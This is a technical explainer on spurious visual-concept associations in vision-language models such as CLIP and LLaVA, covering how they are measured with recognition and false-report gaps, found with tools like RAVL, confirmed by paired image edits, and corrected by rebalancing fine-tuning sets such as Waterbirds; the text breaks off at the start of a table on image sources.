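# Correcting spurious visual-concept associations in vision-language models through targeted fine-tuning

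## What a spurious association is and where it comes from

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together, for example to match pictures to captions or answer questions about a picture. These models learn from very large collections of images paired with text, in which some things nearly always appear together, such as waterbirds and water, pacifiers and babies, or fire hydrants and roads. A model can learn a spurious association from these pairings, so that it reports a waterbird when the picture shows only water. Targeted fine-tuning is further training, usually on a modest set of examples chosen to break that association while preserving the model's other abilities.

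The target concept is what the model should recognise, such as "waterbird". A cue is a visual feature that tends to appear with the target concept but is not part of it, such as water. A spurious association is a learned link that makes the cue alone raise the model's score for the target concept. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines a spurious attribute as one that a network is likely to use to tell classes apart, because it correlates strongly with the class label, but that is not part of the concept. *MM-SpuBench* (2024) extends the idea to models that take an image and a question, and divides each input into core features, spurious features and noise. The question's wording can therefore also contain a misleading cue, although *MM-SpuBench* argues that wording usually correlates only weakly with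 any particular answer.

Sorting images by whether they contain the concept and the cue gives four groups: both, concept-only, cue-only and neither. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, use this partition with a fire hydrant as the concept and a street as the cue, and their results for Llama-3.2, a model from Meta that answers in words, show the two symptoms of a spurious association. The model recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% of hydrants in unusual settings such as a warehouse. Given a street without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often as it did for a random picture without a hydrant. So it misses the concept when the cue is absent, and it reports the concept when only the cue is there. Each symptom has its own measure, a difference between two rates of the answer "yes":

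$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{both}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{concept-only})$$

$$\text{false-report gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{cue-only}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{neither})$$

Hosseini and colleagues found both gaps in all five models they tested. The newest, Qwen3.5 from 2026, recognised objects in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, 96.9% of the time with the cue and 86.4% without it. Its rate of false reports rose from 0.3% without the cue to 6.8% with it, and from 1.9% to 18.8% on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These figures are averages over object classes, and because the researchers kept the cue with the largest gap for each class, they overstate the typical link.

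### Two designs of model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a dual encoder. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called an embedding, and a separate network, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. Both vectors lie in the same space, so their inner product can measure how well the picture and caption match.

Training runs on batches of *N* image-caption pairs. Write *u<sub>i</sub>* for the embedding of image *i* and *v<sub>i</sub>* for the embedding of its caption. The CLIP loss, a contrastive loss, pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch:

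$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is close to one when image *i* matches its own caption far better than any other caption, and the right-hand fraction is close to one when caption *i* matches its own image far better than any other. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these fractions, and it is learned during training along with the model's weights.

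A trained dual encoder can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model embeds the captions and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. Because the choice depends only on similarity, anything in the image that moves its embedding towards the waterbird caption, whether a webbed foot or a lake, makes the model more likely to choose that class.

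A generative vision-language model answers in words. LLaVA, an openly available example, has three parts. CLIP's image encoder computes visual features, a small network called the projector maps them into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model takes them in together with the question and writes the answer. According to *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025), developers usually start with a pretrained image encoder, typically keep it frozen, train the projector, and then fine-tune the projector and language model on conversations and question-answer pairs.

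A spurious association can arise in more than one part of a vision-language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, without a language model, and found an average recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to the gap they had measured in the complete Qwen2-VL model. At least part of the problem is therefore in the encoder. They also gave the complete models entirely black pictures and asked about objects from HardImageNet, a set of photographs with strong cues. Qwen2-VL answered "yes" 6.6% of the time and Llama-3.2 4.9%, while LLaVA never did. Because a black picture contains no visual cues, these answers more likely come from the language side.

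### How co-occurrence becomes a link

The CLIP loss compares whole images with whole captions, without specifying which part of a picture a word refers to. Any feature that separates the right caption from the others in the batch will lower the loss. For example, the image encoder can match a photograph of a gull over a lake to its caption by using the shape of the bird or, if few other pictures in the batch contain a lake, by using the lake. If gulls and lakes nearly always appear together, both features lower the loss by about the same amount, and the few exceptions have too little effect on training to separate them. Training a generative model on question-answer pairs can produce spurious associations in the same way, because it rewards the right answer regardless of which feature the model used.

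For pre-training, the first and largest round of training, Qu and Xie measured how closely errors follow co-occurrence. They counted words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and computed for each pair of words the pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{pmi}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

A pair's mutual information is high when its two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so a pair does not score low merely because both words are rare. They then generated a synthetic image for each of 200,000 pairs of an ImageNet class and another object, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the class. Accuracy rose with the pair's mutual information (r = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. This gap was only slightly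 smaller in the largest of four models (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points). When they pasted a small picture of another object into real ImageNet photographs, the correlation was weaker (r = 0.75), but the gap was still 10 points.

The pattern also appears in a generative model. Qu and Xie built a LLaVA on top of the LAION-trained CLIP and found gaps of 15 points on two sets of questions about images, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62. The model also answered "yes" more readily when the words of the question often occur together in captions. They read this as a bias towards "yes" regardless of the picture, but measured it only on questions whose true answer was "yes", where better recognition would have the same effect. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) tests for such a bias more directly, with questions about absent objects and events that commonly accompany what is present,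 and attributes the resulting false reports to co-occurrence in the pre-training data.

This evidence is correlational, since none of these studies retrained CLIP on captions with altered co-occurrence. Fine-tuning requires little enough compute to make such an experiment practical. In *RAVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) built fine-tuning sets that paired a chosen image feature with a chosen label, such as a red rectangle with one handwritten digit, and assembled 654 fine-tuned models with a known planted link. They also give the example of a set of animal pictures in which butterflies usually sit on flowers. A model fine-tuned on it is likely to fail on butterflies without flowers and on other animals with flowers, which are the concept-only and cue-only groups, respectively. Sets for specialised domains, such as chest X-rays with physicians' reports, are often small, and a small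 set contains few counterexamples to a chance correlation.

The two origins can be quite independent, as in the case of hair colour. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that an image classifier trained on CelebA in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 94.8%, but only 41.1% on the group it handled worst. Yang and colleagues report that pre-trained CLIP has no such weakness with blond men, and Hosseini and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL classified 96.6% of them correctly without training on CelebA. Web-scale pre-training evidently did not produce this link between hair colour and gender, but careless fine-tuning could.

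### Waterbirds, and what an average conceals

Sagawa and colleagues built the most common test set for spurious associations. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs, labelled each as a waterbird or a landbird by species, and pasted it onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. With "waterbird" as the target concept and water as the cue, the 4,795 training images fall into the four groups as follows.

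| Group | Images | Training count | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Concept-only | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Cue-only | Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Neither | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |

Waterbirds make up 23% of all the training images but 85% of those with a water background, so the background helps predict the label. A rule that labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every image with a land background "landbird" classifies 1,057 + 3,498 = 4,555 images (95.0%) correctly without using any of the bird's pixels. It misclassifies the other 240, in which the bird and background don't match.

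That example is the reason for reporting two numbers. If *a<sub>g</sub>* is the accuracy on group *g*, and *n<sub>g</sub>* of the *n* training images belong to that group, then

$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_g a_g .$$

The background rule has a weighted average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set, to have enough rare cases to measure, so the rule's unweighted average over the test images would be 50%. They therefore weight each test group by its share of the training set, and Yang and colleagues do the same.

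A trained network does better than the rule, but it also does much worse on its worst group than on average. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in the ordinary way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On the training images it scored 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had fitted these exceptions without learning what makes them waterbirds, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the association is gone.

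The Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Two training methods scored higher on a deliberately shifted version of the data than on the original, an odd result that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) attributes to this known error. Differences of a few points in worst-group accuracy on the uncorrected set therefore deserve some suspicion.

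Models never trained on Waterbirds also show the association. Yang and colleagues tested two of the original CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the other with a larger vision transformer (ViT-L/14). Hosseini and colleagues later gave three generative models the same task, using a question that listed the species that count as waterbirds.

| Model | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
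|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.4% | **44.9%** | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 99.3% | 90.2% | **34.0%** | 55.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 96.0% | **64.0%** | 81.4% | 94.6% |
| LLaVA | 99.8% | 77.4% | **13.2%** | 59.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 70.9% | **39.0%** | 79.9% | 94.3% |

Every model in the table does worse on each kind of bird when the background doesn't match the bird. But the worst group, in bold, differs between the two CLIP models and among the generative models, so anyone correcting a model has to measure all four groups on that model rather than assume its worst group is the same as another model's.

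The CLIP rows also show that worst-group accuracy does not measure how much the background affects a model. The vision transformer has lower worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-50, 34.0% against 44.9%, but the background affects it less. Changing from the matching to the contradicting background lowers its accuracy by 9 points on landbirds and 22 on waterbirds, against 49 and 33 for the ResNet-50. Its errors come largely from a tendency to answer "landbird", even for waterbirds on water. Removing the influence of water would not correct that tendency. Hosseini and colleagues also caution that pasted birds look unnatural and that the artificial look itself may cause errors.

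### Cue, context or defining feature

A model can lose accuracy when a feature is missing even if that feature is not spurious. Yang and colleagues contrast a model that fails on boats without water in the background with one that fails on taxis that are not yellow. They consider the water spurious but treat yellow as a healthy attribute that is part of the definition of the class. In their view, the model relies on yellow too heavily, given that some taxis are other colours.

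The taxi seems a harder case. A counterfactual image changes one thing in a picture and keeps the rest the same. Painting a taxi white or a private car yellow doesn't change whether it is a taxi, so by this test colour isn't a defining feature, and the roof sign comes closer to being one. Yet where nearly all cabs are yellow, colour is good evidence, and a model that ignored it would do worse on a distant cab whose sign is too small to make out. A busy street is weaker evidence, but it rightly makes a taxi more likely when the vehicle is blurred. Relying on either cue becomes a fault when it outweighs the object in plain view, so that the model rejects a white taxi with a legible sign or reports a taxi for any yellow van.

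Hosseini and colleagues turned the distinction into questions for GPT-4. A candidate counts as a possible cue only if it can exist without the object, is not part of the object, does not nearly always appear with the object, and is not a feature of nearly every such object. These questions correctly exclude a laptop's screen, but they can also exclude too much. In one worked example, a railroad counts as inseparable from a train, so the questions would rule out an association that a picture of a locomotive in a museum might expose. Whether a taxi's yellow color meets the last condition depends on whether nearly all taxis in the city are yellow. Someone who knows where the model will be used has to decide that before training begins.

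## Finding the association and confirming that the model relies on it

Someone who wants to correct a model often knows only that it does badly on a particular class. Tracing the errors to a cue takes four steps. The first is to list things that tend to appear with the target concept, and the second is to measure how much the model's accuracy depends on each of them. Software can do most of the work in these two steps. A person then decides which of the influential cues are spurious. The fourth step is an intervention, which changes only the suspected cue in a set of images to test whether the model's answers change. Without it, fine-tuning may be wasted on breaking an association that the model never had.

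### Tagging objects and comparing accuracy

Yang and colleagues list candidate cues with an open-vocabulary detector, a network that finds objects in a picture from their names and so has no fixed set of categories. They give the detector, OWL-ViT, the object names from Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs, and it tags each image with the objects it finds. For each class and each tag *s*, they then compute the difference

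$$\delta(D,s)=\text{acc}(D\mid s=1)-\text{acc}(D\mid s=0)$$

where *D* is the set of images of that class, the first term is the accuracy on images with the tag, and the second is the accuracy on images without it. Every image in *D* contains the target concept, so δ compares the "both" group with the concept-only group. It is the recognition gap again, with "chose the right class" in place of "yes". Yang and colleagues kept the five tags with the largest δ for each class and then ranked these across classes.

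They applied this to ImageNet and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and reported these examples:

| Class | δ (points) | Cue | Class the model confuses it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | 62.1 | Baby | Water bottle |
| Can opener | 45.2 | Can | Letter opener |
| Eraser | 18.5 | Hand | Pencil case |
| Whistle | 15.2 | Ring | Padlock |
| Pencil sharpener | 8.4 | Pencil | Pencil case |

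Elsewhere, the paper reports a drop for the pacifier of 69.1 points in its description of the data and 69.2 points on the validation set, where the model recognised 30.8% of pacifiers without a baby. All three figures show a very large gap, but its exact size is uncertain. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so one image changes the accuracy of either subgroup by at least two points. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the detection on the training images.

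The list of names limits what this method can find. Yang and colleagues removed every name that is also a class in the fine-tuning data, so the method would miss a cue that is itself an ImageNet class. An object detector also has no tag for properties such as dim light or low contrast. Yang and colleagues suggest adding these properties to the images' metadata and comparing accuracy on them in the same way.

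When many tags are ranked, some can also rank highly by chance. Suppose that a model recognises half of the images in a class whatever else is in them, and that only ten of the images lack a certain tag. The chance that the model recognises at most one of those ten is 11/1024, or about 1%, which would give the tag a gap of about 40 percentage points or more. Among 100 irrelevant tags of this kind, the chance that at least one shows such a gap is about two in three, if the tags are independent of each other. Requiring a minimum number of images both with and without the tag reduces this risk, as does finding the cue on one half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half.

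For models that answer in words, Hosseini and colleagues ask GPT-4 for 32 candidate cues per class and filter them. They then rank the images by how confidently OWLv2, a later detector of the same family, finds each cue. They compute the gap between the 50 or 100 highest-ranked images and the same number of lowest-ranked ones, averaged over three wordings of the question. Leaving out the middle of the ranking avoids most of the doubtful detections. People who checked a sample agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in 93% of cases on COCO and 90% on ImageNet.

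Hosseini and colleagues ran the same ranking on images without the target concept to measure the false-report gap, which δ leaves out. For LLaVA and the concept "bird", the strongest cue was a bird feeder. This half of the test is reliable only if objects without a label are absent from the image. The researchers had to drop keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from the COCO results because these objects often appear unlabeled in COCO images, so a correct "yes" would have counted as a false report.

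### Tracing errors to image regions

RAVL's discovery stage works on parts of images and does not require a list of names. Varma and colleagues start with a labelled validation set and divide each image into regions, using either quadrants or boxes that a network proposes around likely objects. The image encoder of the model under study computes an embedding for each region. The K-medoids clustering algorithm then groups similar regions around representative examples, so one cluster might contain flowers and another wings. RAVL tries between two and five clusters per class and keeps the number that separates the regions best.

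Two scores follow. The cluster influence score estimates whether a feature causes errors. For a cluster *c* and a class *y*, let *p*<sub>in</sub> be the accuracy on images of that class with a region in the cluster, and *p*<sub>out</sub> the accuracy on the rest of the class. Only classes with *p*<sub>in</sub> below *p*<sub>out</sub> count, because there the feature goes with worse performance. For each misclassified image in such a class, RAVL finds the region most similar to the wrong label that the model chose. The score is the share of these errors in which that region belongs to the cluster:

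$$H_c^y=\frac{\text{errors whose most similar region to the wrong label is in } c}{\text{all errors on images of class } y \text{ with a region in } c},\qquad H_c=\max_y H_c^y$$

RAVL discards clusters with a score below 0.25 and ranks the rest by the cluster performance gap:

$$G_c=\sum_y w_y\,\lvert p_{\text{in}}^y-p_{\text{out}}^y\rvert,\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}^y,\,n_{\text{out}}^y)}{n_{\text{in}}^y+n_{\text{out}}^y}$$

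Here *n*<sub>in</sub> and *n*<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of images with and without the feature. The weight is 1 when they are equal and approaches 0 when one is tiny, which makes the score less sensitive to the flukes described above.

An invented example shows how the scores work. A model has to tell butterflies from spiders in 200 validation images, and one cluster contains flowers.

| Class | With flowers | Recognised | Without flowers | Recognised |
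|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 60 | 54 (90%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Spider | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 76 (95%) |

Spiders are the only class that the model classifies less accurately when flowers are present, so the influence score uses the 12 images of spiders on flowers that the model classified as butterflies. Suppose the region most similar to "butterfly" is a flower in 9 of these images and part of the spider in the other 3. The influence score is then 9/12 = 0.75, well above the cut-off. For the performance gap, butterflies have a weight of 2 × 40/100 = 0.8 and contribute 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. Spiders have a weight of 2 × 20/100 = 0.4 and contribute 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. The performance gap is therefore 0.32 + 0.22 = 0.54.

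Suppose a second cluster shows butterfly wings, which are visible in 90 of the butterfly pictures and hidden in 10. The model recognises 72 of the 90 (80%) and 2 of the 10 (20%). The plain difference δ is 60 points for wings and 40 for flowers, so a ranking by δ would put wings first, and a person would have to reject them. In RAVL, no class does worse when wings are visible, so the wing cluster has no errors that could put it above the cut-off, and RAVL discards it.

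Varma and colleagues tested the discovery stage on their 654 models with planted associations. They had kept a model only if, in each of three training runs, the planted feature changed accuracy by more than 10 points both on images of the linked class without the feature and on images of another class with it. They measured precision among the top ten, which is the share of the ten most typical regions in the highest-ranked cluster that contained the planted feature.

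| Method | All 654 models | 168 models with the strongest associations (over 40 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Differences in accuracy, after Yang and colleagues | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| RAVL | 61.8 | 91.1 |

Differences in accuracy did no better than chance overall and were useful only for strong associations. An experiment on 171 of the models, all fine-tuned on photographs, separates the contributions of the two scores. Ranking by the unweighted gap gave a precision of 21.2, adding the weight raised it to 40.9, and adding the influence score raised it to 46.0. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving lopsided comparisons less weight, which anyone using δ can also do.

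These results are probably better than RAVL would achieve in practice, because in the tests on photographs it received hand-drawn boxes around the objects. It can also find only features that occupy a region of the image. Varma and colleagues say it is not designed for properties of the whole image, such as brightness.

### Finding patterns without labels

The methods described so far require a class label for each image, but a model used for image search may have no classes. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the images a model ranks highest for a query such as "person". A captioning model describes each image, a language model extracts the objects and attributes from the captions, and clustering merges synonyms. If "smiling" appears in 30% of all captions but in 42% of those for the top-ranked images, the model associates smiling with the query. The method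 reports such a difference when its 95% confidence interval, computed by resampling the images, excludes zero.

The captioner makes mistakes, and Parent and colleagues prove that these need not change the direction of the result. Suppose that it mentions a thing with probability α when the thing is present and β when it is absent. Then, on average,

$$\text{observed shift}=(\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true shift}$$

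With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true shift of 20 points is measured as 14. The measured shift has the right sign whenever α exceeds β. But the proof assumes that both probabilities are the same among the top-ranked images as elsewhere. A captioner with the same association as the model under study could mention water more readily in pictures of waterbirds, which would break the assumption.

On portraits, 14 of 15 shifts kept their sign in a second collection of faces, which is good evidence that the shifts come from the model rather than from one set of photographs. Parent and colleagues also used images' similarity to 16 of the extracted terms to predict which images would rank in the top 5%. The average AUROC was 0.93, meaning that a random top-ranked image scored above a random other image 93% of the time on average. The terms therefore follow the ranking closely, but a legitimate term would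 too, as "necklace" might for the query "jewellery". Their Waterbirds test shows that words such as "water" and "trees" are frequent in the captions of the test images. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because those words would be frequent whether or not the model relied on the background.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, present CHORD, which uses class labels but no labels for cues or groups. It starts from the idea that a pattern hidden in one network's features may be plain in another's. Several pre-trained image encoders, among them those of CLIP and BLIP, each split every class in two. Write *z<sub>i</sub>* for the features of image *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* for its class and μ for the average features of a class. An encoder marks the image as an outlier if

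$$\lVert z_i-\mu_{y_i}\rVert^2-\min_{u\neq y_i}\lVert z_i-\mu_u\rVert^2>0,$$

that is, if the image lies closer to the average of another class than to its own. A waterbird photographed in a forest might lie closer to the average landbird.

CHORD then tests each proposed split on the features of the model that needs correcting. It learns to shrink the feature dimensions where the two halves of each class differ. Some images whose original features were closest to another class then move closest to their own. CHORD treats these images as likely members of the neglected group and samples them more often when it retrains the final classification layer. A ResNet-50 corrected this way reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% after ordinary training.

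The splits proposed by the other encoders do contribute to the result. On CelebA, the method reached 84.3% with the model's own features alone, and replacing the splits from all six other encoders with random ones reduced the result to 75.3%. But in a separate comparison, adding a single random split to the model's own splits raised accuracy slightly, from 82.4% to between 83.2% and 83.8%, so a small gain from adding one encoder doesn't prove that the encoder found a bias.

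CHORD has two drawbacks for this task. Li, Liu and colleagues corrected ordinary classifiers and used vision-language models only to help propose splits. CHORD also outputs a set of weighted images without naming the cue, so a person would have to look through them and guess what they have in common before judging whether the cue is spurious or building counterfactual images.

### Deciding whether a cue is spurious

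A large gap can come from a defining feature, such as the butterfly's wings, as easily as from a spurious one. Yang and colleagues leave it to a practitioner or an expert in the field to decide which it is. That person may also consult attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. Judging a short list of pairs such as "pacifier, baby" takes far less work than labelling every image.

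Some pairs are easy to judge. A pacifier on a table is still a pacifier, and a model for sorting product photographs has to recognise it there. "Whistle, ring" is harder, because the detector may have tagged a small metal ring for the whistle's cord, which is arguably part of the object, or a ring on someone's finger, which is not. The expert should look at a sample of images from each side of the comparison, with the detected boxes drawn in, rather than decide from the name alone.

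Varma and colleagues ran RAVL on publicly available models and found several associations that require judgement about whether to correct them. One CLIP model was 48.2 points more accurate on fast food restaurants when the picture contained a shop sign. Another was 24.3 points more accurate on pubs when people were present, and a third model was 23.3 points more accurate on restaurant patios when there were chairs. Signs and chairs are reasonable evidence of what a place is, and training a model to ignore them would probably make it worse. People are weaker evidence of a pub, and a model that has to recognise empty pubs should not depend on them.

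In a chest X-ray model, metal clips in the patient's clothing raised accuracy on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) by 15.3 points. Clothing is not a sign of heart disease, so the association is clearly spurious. The size of the increase is less certain because the disease labels came from another neural network. If the clips influenced that network too, part of the increase could reflect an error that both networks share.

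### Why a gap in accuracy is not proof

Pictures with the cue may differ from pictures without it in other ways that affect the model's accuracy. Suppose a model ignores babies and recognises 90% of pacifiers that are large and sharp in the picture, but only 30% of those that are small or oddly shaped. If 80% of the pictures with a baby show large, sharp pacifiers, accuracy on them is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. If only 30% of the pictures without a baby do, accuracy there is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48%. The gap is 30 points, although the baby has no effect on the model.

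In general, let *d* stand for the kind of picture, and let *a*(*d*, 1) and *a*(*d*, 0) be the accuracy on that kind with and without the cue. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$\delta=\underbrace{\sum_d P(d\mid \text{cue})\,[a(d,1)-a(d,0)]}_{\text{effect of the cue}}+\underbrace{\sum_d\,[P(d\mid \text{cue})-P(d\mid \text{no cue})]\,a(d,0)}_{\text{different mix of pictures}}$$

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is (0.8 − 0.3) × 90 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 30 = 30 points. The second part can also be negative, and then the gap understates how much the model relies on the cue.

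The can opener may be a real case of such a mixture. Yang and colleagues point out that can openers come in many shapes, and that CLIP can still classify an unusual one correctly when a can is in the picture. The can and the opener's shape probably both matter, and the 45-point gap doesn't separate their effects. Openers and cans also share shiny metal parts, which makes it hard to separate the object's features from the cue's. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on can openers and letter openers, none of the five methods raised worst-group accuracy more than one point above the original 75%, and most lowered it. That would be expected if unfamiliar shapes caused many of the errors.

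One partial remedy is to compare only pictures in which features such as the object's size and sharpness are about the same. This removes only the differences that someone thought to measure.

### Changing only the cue

An intervention removes the problem by using each picture as its own comparison. Take *n* pictures and make two versions of each, *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>+</sup> with the cue and *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>−</sup> without it, keeping everything else the same. Then

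$$\text{effect of the cue}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{+})-f(x_i^{-})\right]$$

where *f* is 1 if the model reports the target concept and 0 if it doesn't. The same pacifier appears in both versions at the same size and angle, so its difficulty cancels out. For a dual encoder, *f* can also be the similarity to the concept's caption, which reveals smaller effects because it changes even when the chosen class stays the same.

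The test needs pictures both with and without the concept, because a model may show one of the two symptoms and little of the other. For instance, the model should still answer "no" when a baby is added to a picture with no pacifier.

The editing itself can also cause errors. Suppose that removing the baby lowers accuracy on pacifiers from 90% to 50%. Before attributing all 40 points to the baby's absence, one should remove an equally large but irrelevant object, such as a cushion, from the same pictures. If that lowers accuracy to 84%, about 6 points come from the editing and about 34 from the baby's absence.

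In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated both the search for a cue and the test of whether a model relies on it. Their agent, SAIA, is a language model that can query the model under study, retrieve the images it scores highest, generate new images and edit existing ones. Once SAIA has a hypothesis about the cue, it uses an image generator to make new pictures of the concept with and without that cue. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, it revises its hypothesis and starts again, up to ten times, though most runs end after two to four rounds. In one run, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by educational settings. Among the new pictures, those of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so the agent changed its explanation.

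SAIA also found that CLIP's image encoder recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds. This is stronger evidence than a gap measured on existing photographs, because the agent chose which pictures contain the cue. But it is weaker than a paired edit, because a generator asked for a teacher in a park may also change the teacher's clothes, pose or size. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) compares accuracy on ten generated images with the suspected cue and ten without it, so its check has the same limitation.

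Hosseini and colleagues kept the scene in real photographs but deleted the parts of the input that covered the object before the image encoder processed them. They then asked the model whether the object was there. On COCO, Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" for 35.3% of the pictures with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without it. For ordinary pictures that never contained the object, the rates were 13.5% and 1.8%. The higher rates may come partly from the deletion itself, since pictures with missing pieces are unlike anything in training and the hole may still reveal the object's outline. The difference between 35.3% and 15.1% also compares different photographs, so it doesn't isolate the cue's effect. To isolate it, the researchers would have had to remove the cue from the same pictures as well.

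The result of a paired test determines what to train on. If removing the baby lowers accuracy on pacifiers much more than the control edit does, the model needs training pictures that show pacifiers and babies separately. If removing the baby hardly changes accuracy and the model still misses small pacifiers, it needs more pictures of small pacifiers, and training it to ignore babies would not help.

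## Building the image set

Once an intervention confirms that the model relies on a cue, the next step is to collect images in which the cue no longer predicts the target concept. Concept-only images, such as waterbirds in a forest, teach the model that water isn't necessary for the label "waterbird", and cue-only images, such as landbirds over a lake, teach it that water isn't sufficient.

If the set contains only one of these groups, the model may learn a simpler rule than recognising the concept. Suppose the training question is always "Is there a waterbird in this picture?" If every new image is concept-only, the answer is always "yes", and the model can lower its loss by answering "yes" more often to any picture. It will then miss fewer waterbirds but report more that aren't there. If every new image is cue-only, the answer is always "no", and the model may stop recognising waterbirds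 on water. A set made up of equal numbers of both groups and nothing else also fails, because the answer is "no" for every picture with water and "yes" for every picture without it, so the model could answer correctly by reversing the association. The set therefore also needs ordinary pictures, in which the concept and the cue are both present or both absent.

### Adding images or cutting them

The background is uninformative when waterbirds make up the same share of the images on water as of the images on land. Writing *n* for the number of images in a group, this is the same as requiring

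$$n_{\text{both}}\times n_{\text{neither}}=n_{\text{concept-only}}\times n_{\text{cue-only}}$$

In the Waterbirds training set, the left side is 1,057 × 3,498 = 3,697,386, about 359 times the right side, which is 56 × 184 = 10,304. The table shows how adding or cutting images changes the two shares.

| Training set | Total images | Waterbirds among images on water | Waterbirds among images on land |
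|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,795 | 85.2% | 1.6% |
| Add 1,001 waterbirds on land | 5,796 | 85.2% | 23.2% |
| Add 3,314 landbirds on water | 8,109 | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Add both | 9,110 | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Cut every group to 56 | 224 | 50% | 50% |
| Cut to 56 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on each background | 480 | 23.3% | 23.3% |

Adding only waterbirds on land doesn't change how strongly water predicts a waterbird, because landbirds on water are still scarce. If the added images show only landbirds on water, water becomes a much weaker predictor, but birds on land are still almost always landbirds.

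Adding both takes 4,315 new images. Only the products have to match, though, so 3,606 would be enough. Raising each of the two rare groups to 1,923 images makes waterbirds about 35% of the pictures on each background. It also raises the overall share of waterbirds from 23% to 35%, which could help a model that answers "landbird" too often, as the larger CLIP model did.

Cutting every group to 56 images requires no new images, but it discards 95% of the data. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) tested this same cut with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates classes by a boundary. Of the three methods it compared, the cut gave the lowest error on the worst group but the highest error overall.

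A less severe cut gives a similar trade-off. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained image classifiers on 10% of Waterbirds, about 480 images. A random 10% gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.2%. A 10% sample balanced across the four groups as far as possible, given only 56 waterbirds on land, gave 92.7%. The full set with the two classes weighted equally gave 81.2%, so balance mattered more than size for worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% with the full set to 93.7% with the balanced sample.

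Cutting groups to equal size is more practical with more data. The rarest group in CelebA has 1,387 images, so cutting all four groups to that size still leaves 5,548. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a large network trained on CelebA with equal groups had an error of 15.1% on its worst group. A smaller network trained on all the images, with the rare groups weighted more heavily, had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Their average errors were almost equal. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also cuts groups on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, where its method would run short of training images.

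When a group has only a few dozen images, adding more is usually the better choice. Fifty-six images of waterbirds show only some of the species and poses the model will be used on, and a network can memorise that few. Adding images only helps, though, if the new ones don't introduce another spurious cue.

### Photographs, generated scenes and edits

| Source | Main cost | Realism | Typical faults |
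|---|---|---|---|
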